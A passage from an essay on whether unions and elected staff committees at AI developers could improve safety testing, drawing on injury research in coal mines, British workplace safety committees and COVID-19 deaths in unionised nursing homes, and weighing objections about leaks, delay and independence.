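Unionization was clearly linked to fewer traumatic injuries only in the larger half of mines, and only from about 1999. Studies of the 1970s had found no benefit. Morantz thinks the most promising explanation for the delay is that the union needed years to train its safety committees. A union official told her, "It can take a generation to institutionalize a robust safety culture". AI evaluators might learn faster because they already know how to test a model, but few have represented colleagues.

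### Which workplaces get a union

A simple comparison between union and non-union workplaces can mislead because workers may unionise in response to danger, which researchers call the selection problem. Suppose a union cuts serious injuries at a mine from ten a year to eight, while a safer mine without a union has five. Comparing the two mines would make the union appear to cause three injuries a year, when it actually prevents two.

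Bryson (2016), in *Health and Safety Risks in Britain's Workplaces*, used a survey in which managers at 2,680 British workplaces rated the risks their employees faced from 1 to 10. Managers gave higher risk ratings where a larger share of employees belonged to a union. But they gave lower ratings where safety representatives worked on site than where managers consulted employees directly. Litwin, in *Trade Unions and Industrial Injury in Great Britain*, concluded that unions gravitate to accident-prone workplaces and then reduce injuries there.

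The bias could also go the other way. The AI company most willing to give staff a testing right would probably be one that already took safety seriously. If it then had fewer incidents than its rivals, the testing right might get credit for what its managers would have done anyway.

### The British claim that committees halve injuries

For years, British officials and unions said that union safety committees halved injuries. The claim came from a 1995 analysis of 432 private manufacturing workplaces by Reilly and colleagues. They estimated 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees where management handled safety alone, and 5.7 fewer where unions chose all the employee members of a safety committee. The TUC, the federation of British unions, repeats the claim in *The Union Effect*.

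*The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates* (Nichols, Walters and Tasiran, 2004) could not reproduce this result from the same survey. It estimated 5.1 injuries per 1,000 under management alone and 4.5 with a committee chosen entirely by unions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The original analysis used 42 variables for 432 workplaces, and one industry had only four workplaces, so small differences in how the researchers sorted the workplaces could change the results a lot.

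Even the 1995 figures were weaker evidence for unions than people claimed. They showed 4.9 fewer injuries where a committee had no union-chosen members, almost as large a reduction as with a union committee. Nichols and colleagues accepted only the broader conclusion that companies shouldn't leave safety to management alone.

A 2007 study by the same three researchers found significantly lower injury rates where unions chose some of a committee's members than where workers had no part in managing safety, according to *Facts and figures*, a page from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. British research therefore gives some support to worker involvement, but no reliable estimate of how much a union committee adds.

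Another study for the regulator, HSE's *The role and effectiveness of safety representatives*, lists conditions that make worker representation effective. They include strong laws, effective outside inspection, committed senior managers and support from a union outside the workplace. Most of the workplaces in its case studies lacked these conditions. An American AI developer would lack at least one of them, because no government inspector regularly tests its models.

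### When other people are in danger

The coal-mine results may not carry over to AI. Miners have an obvious reason to use a right to check for gas, because their own lives depend on it, while an evaluator who checks whether a model could help someone make a virus is mostly protecting strangers.

Nursing homes are a closer comparison, because the residents don't belong to the union. *Unions in the United States improve worker safety and lower health inequality* (Dean, McCallum and Venkataramani, 2022) describes two studies of residents' deaths from COVID-19. In New York during the first months of the pandemic, the death rate was 30% lower in homes with a union, after adjusting for other differences. Across the country from June 2020 to March 2021, it was 10.8% lower. The paper estimates that about 8,000 fewer residents would have died in that period if every home had been unionised. This assumes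 that the unions caused the difference.

N95 masks may explain some of the New York result. Unionised homes there were 13.8% more likely to have them, according to George Washington University's *Unionized Nursing Homes Had Fewer COVID-19 Deaths, New Study Finds*. In the national study, the researchers couldn't identify the cause, but suggested it might be paid sick leave, vaccination, or fewer staff working in several homes at once.

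Olson, Rajgopal and Bai (2022), in *Comparison of resident COVID-19 mortality between unionized and nonunionized private nursing homes*, found no such benefit. They argued that the earlier studies would count a home as unionised even if its only union member was a janitor, so they instead counted homes that had notified the government of contract negotiations with a union. Among 14,380 private homes, the median death toll by April 2022 was 10.2% of occupied beds in unionised homes and 10.7% in the others. The difference was not statistically significant, even after they adjusted for residents' age, staffing and the county.

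Their study has problems too. They had to match contracts to homes by name and left out uncertain matches, so they probably counted some unionised homes as non-union, which would make any real difference look smaller. They also counted deaths over two years, so if unions helped mainly by getting scarce masks in spring 2020, the effect would be hard to see in the total.

The US Department of Labor's review *Resident mortality and worker infection rates from COVID-19*, completed in May 2026, raised a separate doubt about the national study. It gave a low rating to the finding that staff in unionised homes had fewer infections, because the researchers hadn't accounted for how often homes tested people. If unionised homes tested more, they would have found more infections, so this flaw may have hidden part of the benefit. The review didn't rate the finding on residents' deaths.

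Research on ordinary care is less encouraging for unions. A 2026 study of nursing homes from 2013 to 2021 found no evidence that unionising reduced the quality of residents' care, according to the John A. Hartford Foundation's *Health Affairs Publishes New Age-Friendly Health Papers in February and March*. But McKnight's, a trade publication, reported that a wider review had found too little evidence to say that unions improve care.

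COVID-19 may also have been an unusually favourable case, because staff and residents could infect each other. Ros Reggans, a nursing assistant in the Chicago area who organised a strike partly over protective equipment, told the researchers, "the safer we are, the safer they are". At an AI developer, protecting staff only sometimes protects other people. A well-rested engineer will probably watch an agent more carefully, but limiting how much violent text evaluators read won't protect a hospital from a cyberattack. Derailments, which fell at three of the four sites in the American railway evaluation, are closer to the nursing-home case because they can endanger both crews and the public.

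### What staff know before anyone else

Supporters of workers' rights at AI companies have an argument that doesn't depend on these studies. Andrias writes that the people who build AI "can see risks before regulators, lawmakers or the public can", and she thinks they understand the systems better than the executives who deploy them. If she is right, the earliest warning of a dangerous model will usually come from an employee, and it will help only if that employee can get someone to act on it.

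The Hugging Face breach supports part of this argument. Two groups at OpenAI saw warning signs before it, and managers could in principle have connected those signs. A staff representative with access to both groups' reports would also have had the chance.

Other evidence suggests insiders miss a lot. Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest incident, and two outside researchers found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system that the company had overlooked. Staff have better access and know more of the background than outsiders, but they can get used to a problem.

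### Promises that management can drop

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of more powerful models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor.

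The old pledge was meant for when pausing would be expensive, which is also when management has most reason to change its mind. Outsiders know this, so they doubt such promises from the start. Lovely calls promises with nothing to back them up "marketing". The staff groups that Astral Codex Ten proposes could back up such promises, even at a company whose employees trust its leaders.

Suppose the pledge had been in a union contract that ran until 2028. Anthropic would have had to persuade the union to change the pledge, or risk losing in arbitration if the company went ahead without adequate safeguards. When the contract expired, the company could probably have refused to renew the clause. The union would have gained time and a public explanation, which may matter a lot in a fast-moving industry.

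The union might also have agreed to drop the pledge. Many employees may share management's view that pausing alone would only let a less careful company take the lead. If that view is right, holding Anthropic to its promise could have made the world less safe.

Such a right also needs someone who wants to enforce it. Lovely recounts that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to clauses that barred military use of the technology and put any future human-level AI under an independent ethics board. The board met only once, in 2015, and DeepMind's founders gave up their attempt to break away after Google raised their pay. A company would have to win over more people in a union than in a small group of founders, but union members might also accept a generous offer.

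### Objections and replies

Union leaders answer to the members who elect them, and those members want pay, secure jobs and, at AI companies, valuable shares. A union might therefore give up a testing right for a better stock award. Even miners don't always put safety first. Officials of the mineworkers' union told Morantz that young miners showed relatively little interest in safety, and one said it had become "very difficult to organize on safety issues".

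Supporters can reply that executives usually have even more money at stake in a release and currently make the decision without any elected check. A contract could also keep testers out of pay talks. But neither answer gives staff a strong reason to protect strangers at their own expense, so the objection is serious.

**Wider access increases the risk of leaks.** Every additional person who reads hazardous transcripts could lose them, sell them or be tricked into revealing them. The vetting and access limits in the illustrative agreement would reduce this risk, and six testers would probably add little to the risk from everyone who already has access. An outside expert who works for several unions would add more. A trusted internal process for raising concerns might prevent some leaks, because employees who can get an answer at work have less reason to go to a journalist, but nobody has tested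 this.

Staff may also resist the logs that a safety committee needs, because the logs record their work as well as the AI agent's. An elected gatekeeper, like those used at airlines, might reassure them, but the recent railway trial shows that workers can doubt promises of confidentiality even when their unions help run the system. AI staff would be more likely to trust a system they had helped design, but some might still refuse to take part.

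**Delay helps less careful rivals.** If staff at one company hold back a model, another company may release something worse. Something similar happened with Project Maven, which Palantir took over after Google left. Lovely replies that workers at the other companies have leverage too, and that one success can inspire others. Staff at rival companies could also make pacts with each other, though this would carry legal risks.

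The length of the delay matters more than either side usually admits. Pausing an internal trial for four hours would hardly affect the race between companies, and a week's hold would rarely decide it. An open-ended veto at one company could do much more damage if its competitors were close behind and less careful. That is a good reason to put time limits on staff powers, but not to withhold information from staff, since sharing it need not delay anything.

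**Employees may want to go faster.** People who join a frontier developer often believe in building powerful AI. Lovely, who supports their organising, doesn't expect them to turn their employers away from trying to automate human work. More than 1,100 employees signed the petition for tools to pace AI development, but because they chose to sign, the petition doesn't show what most staff think. An elected committee that favoured speed could even reduce safety by making a risky release look independently approved.

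A testing right can work even if most employees don't want to slow development, though. Someone eager to release an agent may still want to know whether it steals passwords. The agreement could reserve some seats for people who run evaluations, or let two testers send a dissent to all staff. Neither rule would help if hardly anyone wanted to look for problems.

**Outsiders are more independent** than employees who test their employer's product. An outside auditor has no manager at the company and probably no shares in it, and a regulator can answer to the public. But AI companies currently choose their embedded evaluators and negotiate what they may examine, and most of OpenAI's November projects are temporary. An employee may also know things an auditor might never think to ask about, such as that a particular tool fails every weekend.

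Evidence from other workplaces suggests that government regulation and worker representation work better together. Dean, McCallum and Venkataramani cite research showing that government inspectors were more likely to investigate alleged violations at unionised workplaces. Inspectors also spent more time at unionised coal mines, but Morantz doubts this explains those mines' better safety record, because the extra attention was greatest at small mines and the safety benefit was greatest at large ones. If a government had to choose between funding a capable regulator and requiring staff committees, the regulator would probably do more for the public, but employees at American AI developers don't have that choice today.

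### Facts and authority

People who disagree about these rights are often arguing about both what would happen if staff had them and who ought to decide.

| Dispute | What evidence could show | What evidence can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Members' interests | Whether unions trade safety clauses for pay | Whether people with shares in a company should judge its products |
| Leaks | How often testers cause them | How much risk of theft an extra check is worth |
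| Staff monitoring | Whether hidden names make staff accept logs | How much privacy engineers should give up for public safety |
| Rivals | How long holds last and who gains from them | Whether a company should keep a promise that its rivals never made |
| Speed | What most employees want | Whether their wishes should count if outsiders bear the risk |
| Independence | Whether staff or auditors find more faults | Whom the public should trust with the final decision |

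A company could help answer some of the factual questions with an experiment. Bryson suggests randomly assigning different safety arrangements to workplaces, as researchers already do with school programmes. An AI developer with 20 product teams could give elected testers to ten randomly chosen teams for six months. It could then plant harmless faults in every team's agents and count how many each team found. Planted faults would avoid the reporting problem, because the company would know the true number. The experiment would also measure delays, but would probably be too small to detect a change in rare events such as theft.

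Even a clear result wouldn't settle who should decide. Andrias argues that executives and investors shouldn't decide alone, partly because she wants democratic values to govern technology. That reason could hold even if staff testers found nothing new. A critic could agree that staff would find more faults but still oppose giving them a veto, because the public elects neither a company's employees nor its executives. On that view, staff should have the right to inspect models and warn of dangers, but a government should decide whether a dangerous model can be released.
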